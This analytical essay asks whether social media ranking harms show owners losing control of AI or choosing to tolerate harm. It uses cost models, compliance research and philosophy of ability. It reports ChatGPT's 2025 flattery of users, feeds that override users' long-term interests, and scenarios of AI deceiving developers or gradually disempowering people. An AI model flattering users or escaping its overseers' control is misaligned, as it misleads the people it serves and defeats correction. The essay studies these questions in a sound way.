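# Tolerated or uncontrollable? Reading the record of platform harms as evidence about loss of control

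## How platform harms became evidence about losing control of AI

Social media companies use ranking systems, which are software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or ads in each user's feed, usually by predicting what that user will do with them. Critics have blamed these systems for spreading misinformation and ethnic hatred, and some of these harms lasted for years.

Several well-known writers on artificial intelligence (AI) point to this history as a first case of people losing control of AI. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct, restrain or stop it when they want to. On a platform, the responsible party is the owner (the company and whoever directs it), which has the legal and technical authority to change the system or switch it off.

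A platform harm that lasted for years counts as a loss of control only if the owner wanted to stop it. Sometimes the owner had a workable fix and declined to use it, often because it would have cost money, so the behavior was tolerated. Sometimes the owner made serious attempts and failed, so the behavior was uncontrollable. In other cases nobody tried seriously, so nobody knows whether the owner could have stopped it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because they see only that the harm continues.

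### How a ranking system works

The design is less mysterious than its reputation suggests. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reconstructs it from the companies' own publications and from internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The big platforms differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps.

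The system begins by cutting an enormous stock of posts down to a few hundred candidates. This pass has to be fast and can be crude. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it or commenting on it. The model works mostly from past behavior, by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. (Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.) Next the system combines the estimates into one score. For the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions", it looks roughly like this:

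$$\text{score} = a \times (w_{\text{like}} P_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{comment}} P_{\text{comment}} + w_{\text{reshare}} P_{\text{reshare}} + \dots)$$

Each $P$ is the model's estimate that the user will take that action, each $w$ is a weight that engineers set by hand, and $a$ reflects how close the user is to whoever posted the item. Finally, the system corrects the ranking by spreading out posts from the same source and demoting some posts, which means placing them lower than their score would. For instance, it demotes posts that another program has rated as probable hate speech.

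An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reshare, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reshare. In 2018 Facebook counted one reshare as 30 likes. Ignoring everything else, A scores 0.20 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.65, so B ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Now A scores about 0.21 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks higher, although the prediction model has not changed.

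An owner who dislikes what the system produces can step in at several points:

- The objective, which is whatever the system predicts and maximizes. YouTube ranked videos by expected clicks until 2012, got a flood of clickbait thumbnails, and switched to expected watch time.
- The weights, as in Facebook's change of 2020.
- The filters and demotions. Facebook took dozens of such measures around the 2020 US election.
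- Removal of a post, an account or a whole function, such as the suggestions of groups to join.
- Switching the ranking off and showing posts in order of time, which is close to how Twitter worked before 2016.

Narayanan thinks a large platform with competitors could not realistically go back to showing posts in time order, since Instagram's users were already missing 70% of their feeds in 2016, before the company introduced ranking. The change is technically possible, and his objection is about what the platform would lose by making it.

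Narayanan thinks, though, that engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms, even though they can adjust them. Facebook introduced the 2018 formula to favor friends and family over media and brands, and in 2019 it realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The 2020 correction still weighted comments far above everything else, which probably rewarded posts that start arguments, though Narayanan concedes that nobody can confirm this without more internal documents. It is also hard to reduce a post's reach by the intended amount. When he simulated a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting the chance by 20% shrank the reach tenfold.

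Facebook's engineers caused some of this weakness themselves. As Narayanan reads the internal discussions, they wanted to treat all permitted content neutrally and trusted the data over their own judgment about what should do well. So they gave themselves few controls to adjust.

### The argument that control has already slipped

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, gives the most technical version of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so a capable machine may pursue the stated objective at the expense of the rest, and "we may lose control altogether". His present-day example is the social media feed designed to get clicks. The system can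 show people what they already like, but on Russell's account it will also learn to change them, because more predictable users click more reliably. He has argued elsewhere that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, which would give the system an incentive to make users' views more extreme. Russell states the mechanism as fact but says only that it may be contributing to polarization in many countries.

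There are good reasons to doubt that this is happening on the scale Russell suggests. A system that ranks posts by the immediate reaction it predicts does not favor a post that loses a click today but makes the user more predictable next month. It might still shift people's tastes by accident, but Russell's account requires a system that optimizes over a long horizon. Such methods exist (in 2018, Facebook's engineers described one for deciding which notifications to send), but that does not show that they changed what anybody wanted. Any gain from changing a user's tastes would also have to stand out against ordinary noise and the much easier gain from matching existing tastes. And a user who is introduced to a new channel and then watches it a lot may have gained information without changing preferences.

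Engagement rates don't support Russell's argument either. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributes these low rates to people being hard to predict. The rates don't rule out a small effect across billions of users, but they make it hard to believe that feeds have been very successful at making individuals predictable.

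Even if Russell is right about the mechanism, the owner chose clicks as the objective and could have chosen something else, as YouTube did. Russell cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares uncontrollable AI systems to companies that maximize profit at humanity's expense. A platform includes both a company and an algorithm, and the bad objective may be the company's.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari illustrates the danger of losing control of AI with Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. His main modern case is Myanmar, where Facebook's ranking promoted anti-Muslim posts in 2016 and 2017, around the time of what the Carnegie Endowment describes as the Rohingya genocide. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to prevent this use of its platform. Harari finds the admission evasive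 because it blames users for the hatred and faults the company only for failing to act. He writes that the algorithms, which he thinks resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses, were making "active and fateful decisions by themselves". In his account, they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but they "decided" to spread conspiracy theories.

The word "decided" is fair in the sense that, as far as Harari's account goes, a score determined which readers saw those posts and no employee chose them. But a newspaper's proprietor can overrule or sack an editor, and Harari's account leaves open whether Facebook could similarly have changed the selection had it tried harder.

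Harari's *Nexus* gives some reason to think platforms could reduce the harms their algorithms cause. Dennis Duncan's review in *The New York Times* (2024) cites the book's example of email spam, which once clogged inboxes and then largely disappeared from them. By 2015 Google could claim that Gmail blocked 99.9% of it. "When the tech giants set their hearts on designing better algorithms," Harari writes, "they can usually do it." Spam is a favorable example for his claim, because nearly every recipient wants it gone and a mail service loses little by blocking it, whereas many users click on inflammatory posts. Still, the claim is in tension with Harari's use of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom and cannot stop it.

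Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs" in a tweet quoted in Jasmine Sun's 2025 newsletter essay. Roughly, an AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it should serve want. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman complains that feeds understand a person's short-term preferences very well and use them to override the long-term ones.

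### The reply that the systems did what their owners paid for

Altman's remark raises the question of whose wishes count. Sun uses a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. If the operator is the user, a feed that keeps people scrolling against their own better judgment is misaligned, but if the operator is the company, the same feed may be aligned. Loss of control concerns the people responsible for the system, so the company is the relevant operator for that question.

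The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes this line in his reply to Altman, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). He calls the feeds "clearly aligned to the companies in question" and adds that everyone knows how to serve users far better and why companies don't. He also quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who thinks Altman's example gives the wrong impression of the problem. Lifland worries most that developers will be unable to give a superintelligent AI any goal, short-term or long-term. A feed that reliably pursues the wrong goal is weak evidence for that fear, and perhaps even evidence against it.

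Sun makes a similar case about a chatbot. In April 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them absurdly, endorsing bad business ideas and medical decisions, and many people called it an early alignment failure. Sun agrees that it was an alignment problem but doesn't locate it in the model, since OpenAI could make the model less flattering and eventually did. She attributes it to a conflict between safety and a product team's wish for more approving clicks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real use of AI assistants, provides some evidence that the temptation to seek approval is general. It found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that optimizes for approval could therefore make its assistant more disempowering without meaning to.

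Even in its own defense, Facebook assumed that it controlled its algorithms. It wrote in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that platforms need to be frank about how their algorithms work and give users more control over them, and a company can only give users control that it has.

Mowshowitz and Narayanan disagree about why companies haven't built better feeds. Mowshowitz thinks a better feed is relatively easy to build and that companies choose not to. Narayanan accepts that profit explains a good deal. When Facebook trained a model to demote posts that users rated "bad for the world", the first version worked but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. But he doesn't think profit explains everything, because bad press hurt the companies and some of their staff tried to do better.

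Another obstacle he describes is measurement. Companies judge a change with an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This catches effects that appear within days or weeks. It mostly misses a user who concludes after six months that the app has done them no good, because the company has made many other changes by then. It can't measure damage to a whole society, even in principle, because the comparison group lives in the same society. An owner may therefore sincerely want to stop a harm but be unable to tell whether a fix is working.

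So the slogan that the systems did what their owners paid for is true in some cases, but it is too hasty as a general rule. Whether it fits a particular harm has to be judged from the evidence about that harm.

### Losing control gradually

In the familiar scenarios of losing control of AI, a capable system deceives its developers and suddenly seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no plotting by AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers who can afford their products. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades, and votes and purchases have less influence.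 Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind companies that don't. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. The damage also spreads, as when companies use new wealth to shape the laws meant to restrain them. Eventually people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues think could be permanent.

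Feeds play a small part in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues write that recommendation algorithms and A/B testing have already made content more addictive, and that human creators cater to the algorithms' quirks.

This thesis changes what a tolerated harm is evidence of. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. A feed that faithfully earns money for its owner while making its users worse off is a reasonable small-scale example of what they fear. Showing that Facebook could have fixed its ranking therefore answers the story of the apprentice who could not stop his broom, but it does not answer them. They worry that competition will leave owners unwilling to use the controls they have. That danger is real, but it calls for different remedies than a system that ignores its controls. Laws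 and penalties can change what an owner is willing to do, but only while the owner can still control the system.

### Choice mistaken for inability, and inability for choice

Both mistakes also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as sending email or changing software on a company's servers.

Someone who mistakes a company's choice to tolerate harm for years for an inability to prevent it concludes that companies could not steer even fairly simple prediction software, and so must have little hope of controlling agents. This forecast is too pessimistic about engineering, and it directs effort to the wrong place. Better technical controls do nothing about an owner who already has working controls but prefers the revenue, whereas a fine or a liability rule might. The mistake also makes the owner seem less responsible, because saying that the algorithm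 decided leaves out the managers who chose its objective and the engineers who set its weights.

Someone who mistakes a platform's inability to prevent harm for a choice will blame years of harm on greed and expect a large enough penalty to end it. A government that makes this mistake about AI agents will rely on fines and the owner's off switch, then discover in an emergency that the owner cannot do what the law demands. The mistake also does more damage with agents. A platform whose ranking goes wrong can go back to showing posts in order of time, but an agent may already have sent messages or altered files, which switching it off will not undo.

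## Define what it would have meant to stop the behavior

Whether Facebook could control its algorithm depends on what stopping the harm would have meant. Facebook was unable to remove every false post, but it could have turned the ranking off at any time, so two people with different definitions can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct. Their argument can't be settled from internal documents until they agree on a definition that specifies the behavior, its owner, the period, and the level of harm that would count as stopped.

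The behavior should be something the owner's system does, not the whole harm it contributes to. Facebook could not have ended hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, but it ran the ranking system and so could affect whether that system carried anti-Muslim posts into more feeds. A company that says it did not invent ethnic hatred has not answered a charge about its feed.

Specifying the owner mostly means deciding whose efforts count as attempts to stop the behavior. If a safety team proposes a remedy and the executives reject it, the team's failure doesn't count as an attempt by the owner. An executive's announcement that the company is working on the problem doesn't count either if nobody gets a budget for it.

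The period matters because the answer can change partway through. Facebook weighted reshares heavily from 2018 to 2020 but recognized the danger of viral posts only in 2019. Treated as a single episode, this looks like two years of tolerance. Splitting it at 2019 gives a period in which the company may not have known about the danger and a shorter one in which it knew and took a while to act.

The hardest part of the definition is deciding how much of the behavior can remain. Google claimed that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, which still lets through one spam message in a thousand. Spam is therefore uncontrollable if "stopped" means zero spam, but Google stopped it if the word means that people can use their inboxes. Zero is almost never a sensible level for a system that handles billions of items, but an owner can also choose a level so lax that meeting it doesn't show control.

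Writers on international treaties also ask whether a party that falls short is unable or unwilling to comply. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes in a footnote that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. A platform can similarly meet its own target for removing posts while the harm continues.

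A good record of compliance may only mean that the treaties demanded little, because states choose their treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any damage. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. The paper therefore defines the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. By that measure some famous agreements look shallow. SALT II, the arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by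 50 to 70%.

An outsider judging a platform should use the harm done to people to decide how far the behavior would have to fall to count as stopped, and should do so before looking at what the company achieved. If the company has announced a target, it helps to ask what would have happened without it.

### Six reasons a harm can continue

With the behavior pinned down, the next thing to establish is why it continued. At least six explanations are possible.

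- The owner did not know. Nobody in charge had noticed the harm, or nobody had connected it with the system.
- The owner avoided finding out. Somebody suspected a problem, and the company cancelled the study or never commissioned it.
- The owner knew of a workable fix and refused to pay for it.
- Rivals held the owner back. It would have accepted the direct cost of the fix, but it expected users or advertisers to move to a competitor that did nothing.
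- The owner could not get its own departments to act. The directors gave the order, and the people who ran the product delayed it or watered it down.
- The owner had no working method. It tried in earnest, and nothing brought the harm below the level.

Of the reasons an owner might not stop a behavior, only the lack of a method is a loss of control. An owner who refused the cost of stopping the behavior tolerated it. So did an owner who held back for fear of rivals, at least if the fix would have worked, though the remedy in that case is a rule that binds the whole industry. If an owner never tried because of ignorance, we can't tell whether they could have succeeded. This is true whether the ignorance was honest or deliberate, though the moral difference is large.

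Disagreement among a company's departments is a hard case, because companies, like governments, do not act as one person. Chayes and Chayes describe how an American position on a treaty comes out of a long negotiation among departments that want different things. They add that officials who oppose a treaty usually return when it is carried out and argue about what its words mean. Something similar can happen when an instruction to "reduce harmful content" reaches a team whose bonuses depend on time spent in the app. If the directors pressed the order seriously and still failed, the harm was uncontrollable by the definition used here, even though anyone who edited the software could have changed its behavior. Management would have lost control in that case, but this is weak evidence about whether engineers can steer a machine-learned system.

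A company may have several reasons for not stopping a behavior, either at once or one after another. It may start out unaware of the behavior, then avoid studying it, then learn about it from a journalist and decide that stopping it would cost too much.

### Blunt and targeted measures

When a company says it was unable to stop a harm, the usual reply is that it could have switched off the function responsible. This is true of any function of a company's own website, so by this standard every platform harm was a choice, and the reply is nearly useless for sorting cases. It does rule out a system that nobody can stop, but it can't distinguish an owner who ignored an easy remedy from one who spent years looking for a remedy that didn't exist.

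The important question is usually whether the owner could have stopped the harm without shutting off a whole function. A blunt measure removes the function along with the harm, as when a platform goes back to showing posts in chronological order or stops suggesting groups to join. A targeted measure removes the harm and keeps the function, as when a platform demotes posts that a program rates as probable hate speech. The difference is one of degree, because the program will also flag some harmless posts, and it will flag more of them if its threshold is lowered.

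An invented platform shows how the measures line up. Suppose its feed earns the owner $1 billion a year and shows people dangerous health advice 100 million times a year. The owner has these options:

| Measure | Harmful views left (millions a year) | Cost to the owner ($ millions a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Demote posts that a program rates very likely to be dangerous | 60 | 8 |
| Demote posts that it rates fairly likely to be dangerous | 40 | 30 |
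| Remove the reshare button | 25 | 90 |
| Show posts in order of time | 15 | 300 |
| Close the feed | 0 | 1,000 |

If "stopped" means cutting views to 60 million, the company can stop the harm for $8 million. Cutting them to 40 million would cost $30 million, and the only way to reach 10 million is to close the feed. The same company in the same year can look negligent or helpless, depending on a threshold its critics may never have stated.

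An owner can abuse the distinction between tolerated and uncontrollable harm by insisting that a fix counts only if it requires no sacrifice. Almost any harm is uncontrollable by that standard, so the observer also has to decide how much sacrifice it is fair to expect.

Economists who study mortgage default had to make the same decision. Some borrowers stop paying because they have run out of money. Others could pay but choose to stop because they owe more than the house is worth. Economists call this strategic default. Almost anyone could make one more payment by going without food, so "could have paid" has to mean that the borrower could have paid without giving up more than some stated amount.

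In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015) used explicit thresholds to judge whether households could have paid their mortgages. Among 7,404 American households in the 2009, 2011 and 2013 waves of a long-running survey, they found 248 that were at least two payments behind. They subtracted each household's mortgage payment from its resources and compared the remainder with two benchmarks for living expenses. The generous one was the household's consumption the year before, and the harsh one was a subsistence level defined by the Veterans Administration. About 38% of the defaulters could have paid without consuming less than before. Another 33% could have paid only by cutting back, and almost 30% would have fallen below subsistence.

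The share of households that could have paid is therefore 38% if the standard is keeping up their usual life and about 70% if the standard is survival. Similarly, a claim that a feed's owner could have stopped a harm needs to specify what the owner would have had to give up, because the owner might be able to stop it by closing the feed but not by giving up only 3% of revenue.

Another result gives outsiders reason to be cautious about such budgets. Gerardi and colleagues also looked at households that were not in default, and 80% of those that would have had to cut their consumption to subsistence levels were up to date with their payments. A company's claim that it can't afford a fix deserves at least as much doubt, since companies have more ways of finding money than a family on a subsistence budget.

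### What persistence implies

The table's logic fits into two quantities. Let $c$ be the cost of control, which is what the cheapest measure that brings the harm below the stated level would cost the owner, lost revenue included. Let $v$ be what the continuing harm costs the owner, through fines, lawsuits, bad press, and the loss of users or employees. An owner who weighs only these will stop the harm when $v$ is larger and let it continue when

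$$c > v.$$

An observer who sees a harm continue for ten years can infer that $c$ exceeded $v$ throughout, but not by how much. A harm that costs its owner nothing will continue even if the fix is very cheap.

If the level for the invented feed is 40 million views, $c$ is 30 (in millions of dollars a year). At first $v$, the harm's cost to the owner, is only 10, so the owner does nothing. Then a scandal raises $v$ to 100, and the owner demotes more posts to get below the level. An observer who has never seen the table can infer that $c$ was more than 10, because the harm continued before the scandal, and less than 100, because it stopped afterwards. The harm was also controllable before the scandal, but the owner was unwilling to pay $c$ to stop it.

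Suppose instead that the level is 10 million. The scandal comes and $v$ rises to 100, but the harm stays above the level, because only closing the feed would bring it below and that costs 1,000. This time the observer learns that $c$ is above 100 or that no method exists. The owner can always close the feed, so "no method" has to mean no method short of removing the function. For a platform, $c$ therefore can't exceed the value of the function. That limit disappears in the loss-of-control scenarios that worry AI researchers, because the off switch fails.

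Suppose an observer starts by assigning a 25% probability to each of four possibilities: the fix costs 5, it costs 50, it costs 500, or nothing works short of closing the feed.

With $v$ at 10, the harm continues. That rules out a fix costing 5, because the owner would have bought it, and raises the other three possibilities from 25% to 33% each. The harm's persistence is therefore evidence that nothing works, but only weak evidence. Next, pressure raises $v$ to 100. If the harm stops, the fix cost 50. If it continues, either the fix costs 500 or no fix exists, at 50% each. Pressure alone can't separate those two until it raises $v$ above 500, and few scandals do that. To get further, the observer needs to know what the owner tried.

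The arithmetic assumes that the owner knows both numbers and acts on them. Four of the six reasons are ways this assumption fails or needs amending.

An owner who doesn't know about the harm behaves as if $v$ were zero. An owner may also avoid finding out because knowing would cost it more. Suppose a study would cost 1, and an unfavorable result would raise $v$ from 10 to 40, because the owner would face lawsuits over a harm it had known about or because somebody might leak the study. If $c$ is 30, an unfavorable result would lead the owner to pay for the fix, which it can avoid by skipping the study. Penalties that fall only on owners who knew about a harm therefore give owners a reason not to investigate.

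The comparison can also mislead because one department may pay $c$ while another gains from a lower $v$. Suppose a fix costs 20 and saves the company 50 in legal trouble, but the feed team bears the entire 20 as a missed engagement target and gets credit for only 2 of that saving. The team will resist the fix even though it benefits the company. An outsider who compares 20 with 50 will wrongly conclude that the fix must be technically impossible.

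Rivals change $c$ itself. Suppose two platforms each suffer 25 from a harm. If both remove the function that causes it, each loses 15 in reduced use. If only one does, it loses 60, because 45 worth of its users go to the other platform. Each owner then reasons as follows:

- If the rival acts, an owner who also acts loses 15, while an owner who does nothing loses 25 from the harm but gains 45 in users, and so comes out 20 ahead.
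- If the rival does nothing, an owner who acts loses 60, and an owner who does nothing loses 25.

Each owner does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does, so both do nothing and each loses 25, although each would lose only 15 if they acted together. This is a prisoners' dilemma. The cost of control is 60 for an owner acting alone and 15 for each owner under a rule that binds both. A penalty of 40 on any platform that keeps the function would end a harm that neither owner would end by itself. If the rival kept the function, an owner would lose 65 by keeping it and 60 by removing it. If the rival removed it, the owner would lose 20 by keeping it and 15 by removing it.

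Pledges between rivals are a weak substitute for such a rule. Downs and colleagues model a comparable case, in which two states agree to cut their tariffs from 100% and each can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Deeper cuts need harsher penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. An industry code that no one enforces will therefore tend to contain promises that its members can easily keep.

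A company's lobbying is also a rough test of its claim that competition kept it from stopping a harm. A company that wants to stop and fears only its rivals should welcome a law that forces everyone to stop. If it lobbies against the law, competition was probably not the main obstacle, though it may have other objections to a particular bill, such as paperwork or a badly drafted definition.

### Unable, or unable to bring oneself

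A company that says it can't give up a tenth of its revenue is using "can't" loosely. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Estlund (2011) says a person is able to do something exactly when, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed." He is responding to critics of demanding theories of justice, who often argue that people are too selfish to live up to them and that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. Estlund accepts that inability cancels a duty but denies that selfishness is an inability.

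Each part of this definition helps in judging platforms. "Tend to succeed" excludes luck. Estlund says that anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody has the ability to do so. Similarly, a harm that dips for one month after a ranking change does not prove that the owner could have kept it down. "Not give up" sets a minimum for a serious attempt. By Estlund's test, Facebook was able to demote the posts that users had rated "bad for the world", because it was succeeding and gave up when people opened the app less often.

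The condition that she would succeed "were she to try" can be hard to apply because it concerns something that may never have happened. Estlund's example is a man so uncaring that he is certain never to help his neighbor. He can still help her, because he would tend to succeed if he tried. Everyone knows enough about ordinary favors to be confident of that. Nobody knows enough to be that confident about an untried change to a ranking system, so a harm that no one seriously tried to stop counts as untested and can't simply be recorded as a choice.

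*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) gives the example of Messy Bill, who selfishly dumps his garbage and pleads that he can't bring himself to stop. He has no phobia or illness. He is just lazy, and it would be silly to excuse him. Estlund then imagines a line of people behind Bill with the same plea, and the excuse gets no better even if the line includes the whole human race. Companies often point out that nobody else in their market does what a critic asks. If they mean this as evidence that they are unable to do it, Estlund's example is a good reply, because other companies' inaction shows that the motive is common, not that they are unable to act.

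That reply is weaker if the companies constrain one another, and Estlund also has a case for that. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. An operation without stitching would make the death agonizing. Each doctor intends to play golf whatever the other does. Since Patch won't stitch, Slice ought not to cut, and since Slice won't cut, Patch has nothing to stitch. Neither seems to be breaking a duty, yet the patient seems wronged. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements hold for a combination of actions without binding any single agent.

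Two rival platforms can be in roughly this position. If one removes a harmful function and its users find the same thing on the other, the harm has moved and the company's sacrifice has achieved little. Each owner can stop the harm on its own platform, but neither can stop it for the public by itself. So whether the owner could have stopped the behavior depends on whether the behavior was defined at the start as what one company's system did or as what happened to users in general. The comparison is imperfect because some users stay when a feature disappears, and a lone company that acts usually does some good, whereas a lone surgeon does only damage.

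The philosopher David Wiens disputes Estlund's claim that a person who can't bring herself to do something may still be able to do it, and Estlund answers him in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Forecasters can leave the moral question open, since Bill's trash ends up in the wrong place whichever side is right. The distinction still matters to them because the two kinds of "can't" respond differently to pressure. Estlund himself remarks that threats and incentives will often overcome what looks like a motivational incapacity. A fine for dumping would probably get Bill to the curb, but it wouldn't get a man there who was too ill to lift the bag. In the terms used above, raising $v$ ends a harm that the owner could not bring itself to stop, but not one that the owner had no method for stopping.

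### How other fields separate can't from won't

Gerardi and colleagues found strategic motives in about 38% of households that defaulted on their mortgages. A few years later, another team found a far smaller share, and the reason for the difference should worry anyone who classifies platform harms from the outside.

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, studied the mortgage and bank account records of 3.2 million borrowers at JPMorgan Chase. Researchers often can't see in their data that a household has lost a job, a spouse or its health, so its default can look like a calculated choice. Ganong and Noel therefore looked at defaulters whose houses were worth more than their loans. These borrowers had no reason to walk away, so something must have gone wrong, and the bank records show that their income typically dropped sharply in the months before default. Ganong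 and Noel then compared this group with defaulters who owed more than their houses were worth.

In simplified form, let $d$ be the fall in income before default, beyond any change among underwater borrowers who kept paying. Then

$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{d_{\text{above water}} - d_{\text{underwater}}}{d_{\text{above water}}}.$$

If income falls by 20% before an above-water default and by 18.8% before an underwater one (invented figures), the strategic share is (20 − 18.8)/20, or 6%. If underwater defaulters' income had not fallen, the share would be 100%.

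The two groups' incomes were nearly indistinguishable, and Ganong and Noel conclude that at most 6% of underwater defaults were purely strategic, compared with earlier estimates of 30 to 70%. They again found little strategic default when they applied their method to the household survey that Gerardi and colleagues had used, so the lower estimate came from their comparison group, not from better data.

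The earlier researchers made the natural mistake of assuming that an obstacle they couldn't see didn't exist. Outsiders who study platforms are at least as likely to make it, because they see the harm and the revenue but rarely the failed prototypes. They will tend to blame the harm on greed, sometimes rightly.

An observer can judge whether a platform's owner is unable to stop a harm or is tolerating it by looking at how well the owner stops harms it has no motive to tolerate, such as advertisers paying the company with stolen cards. If it cuts fraud against itself by 95% but technically similar fraud against its users by only 10%, the gap is hard to explain by inability. If it struggles equally with both, inability becomes more believable. The comparison only works when the two problems are about equally hard. Spam, for instance, is probably easier to recognize than incitement in a language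 that few of the company's staff can read.

Ganong and Noel divided the other 94%. In 70% of underwater defaults, misfortune alone was enough to cause the default. In 24%, it took both misfortune and the fall in the house's value. Eliminating misfortune would therefore have prevented 94% of the defaults, and eliminating negative equity would have prevented 30%. These add up to more than 100% because either remedy works on the mixed cases. Platform harms are often mixed in the same way. If a fix costs 30 and the harm costs the owner 20, a fine of 15 would end the harm, and so would an engineer who found a way to make the fix for 15. It is then more useful to ask which change would come sooner than whether the cause was "really" greed or technology.

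Specialists in international law have far fewer cases to compare than mortgage researchers, who had thousands of similar households, and they disagree more. Chayes and Chayes hold that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, or from the time that social and economic change takes. They acknowledge that nobody can verify how well states comply in general, and their working assumption is that states tend to comply. If they are right, the remedy is help and clarification rather than punishment.

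Downs and colleagues reply that this good record reflects undemanding treaties, which nobody has much reason to break. They then look at a demanding one, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships and was broken by several signatories. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and its battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced. A government does not build a ship of nearly twice the declared weight because it misread a clause or lacked administrative capacity. Downs and colleagues think enforcement is indispensable for violations like these.

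Their point about demanding treaties also applies to companies. A platform's good record on promises that required little sacrifice doesn't show how it will behave when keeping a promise requires a large one. Chayes and Chayes also suggest treating ambiguity or incapacity as a lawyer treats a defense, which the party that breached puts forward and others judge for good faith. When an owner pleads inability, others can likewise reasonably ask it to prove what it tried.

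Evidence from the European Union suggests that each camp is partly right. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, collected more than 6,300 violations of European law by member states and tested explanations based on enforcement, administrative capacity and whether a state regards the law as legitimate. An earlier version, Borzel, Dudziak and colleagues (2007), in *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration*, dates the violations to the period from 1978 to 1999 and reports that a model combining enforcement with capacity explained more than the alternatives. Powerful states broke the law most often, while small states with efficient bureaucracies complied best.

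The most instructive comparison is between Italy and the United Kingdom, which was then a member. They had similar political power, so presumably each had about as little to fear from its partners. The United Kingdom complied much better, and Börzel and colleagues point to Italy's far less efficient bureaucracy. Because the two countries had similar power, comparing them isolates the effect of capacity. A researcher could similarly compare two platform companies that earn about the same from a harmful function but differ greatly in engineering capacity. If the stronger company has much less of the harm, engineering capacity matters. If the two are equally bad, the explanation is more likely to be what they both earn from the function. There are only a handful of large platforms, though, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than 6,300 violations.

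The general form of the problem has a name in statistics, partial observability. A two-person committee that must be unanimous offers a simple picture of it. When the motion fails, an outsider doesn't know who voted against it, or whether both did. Poirier (2014), in *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*, restates a model that he had published in 1980 for data of this kind. Two yes-or-no variables, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are hidden, and the researcher sees only their product:

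$$z = y_1 \times y_2.$$

For platforms, let $y_1$ be 1 if the owner is willing to stop a harm and $y_2$ be 1 if it is able to. The harm stops ($z = 1$) only if both are 1. The model, a bivariate probit, ties each hidden variable to measured factors through the normal distribution, so that

$$P(z = 1) = \Phi_2(x_1\beta_1,\; x_2\beta_2;\; \rho).$$

Here $x_1$ contains the factors that affect willingness, $x_2$ contains those that affect ability, and the $\beta$s are their weights. The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on willingness and ability. The joint normal distribution function, $\Phi_2$, combines these into one probability.

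If $\rho$ is zero, the probability of stopping a harm is willingness times ability, so different combinations of the two can give the same probability. Suppose one group of owners is willing 90% of the time and able 20% of the time, and another is willing 20% of the time and able 90% of the time. Both groups stop 18% of their harms. Someone who counts only the harms that continue will find 82% in each group and will not be able to tell which owners were mostly unable to stop them and which were mostly unwilling.

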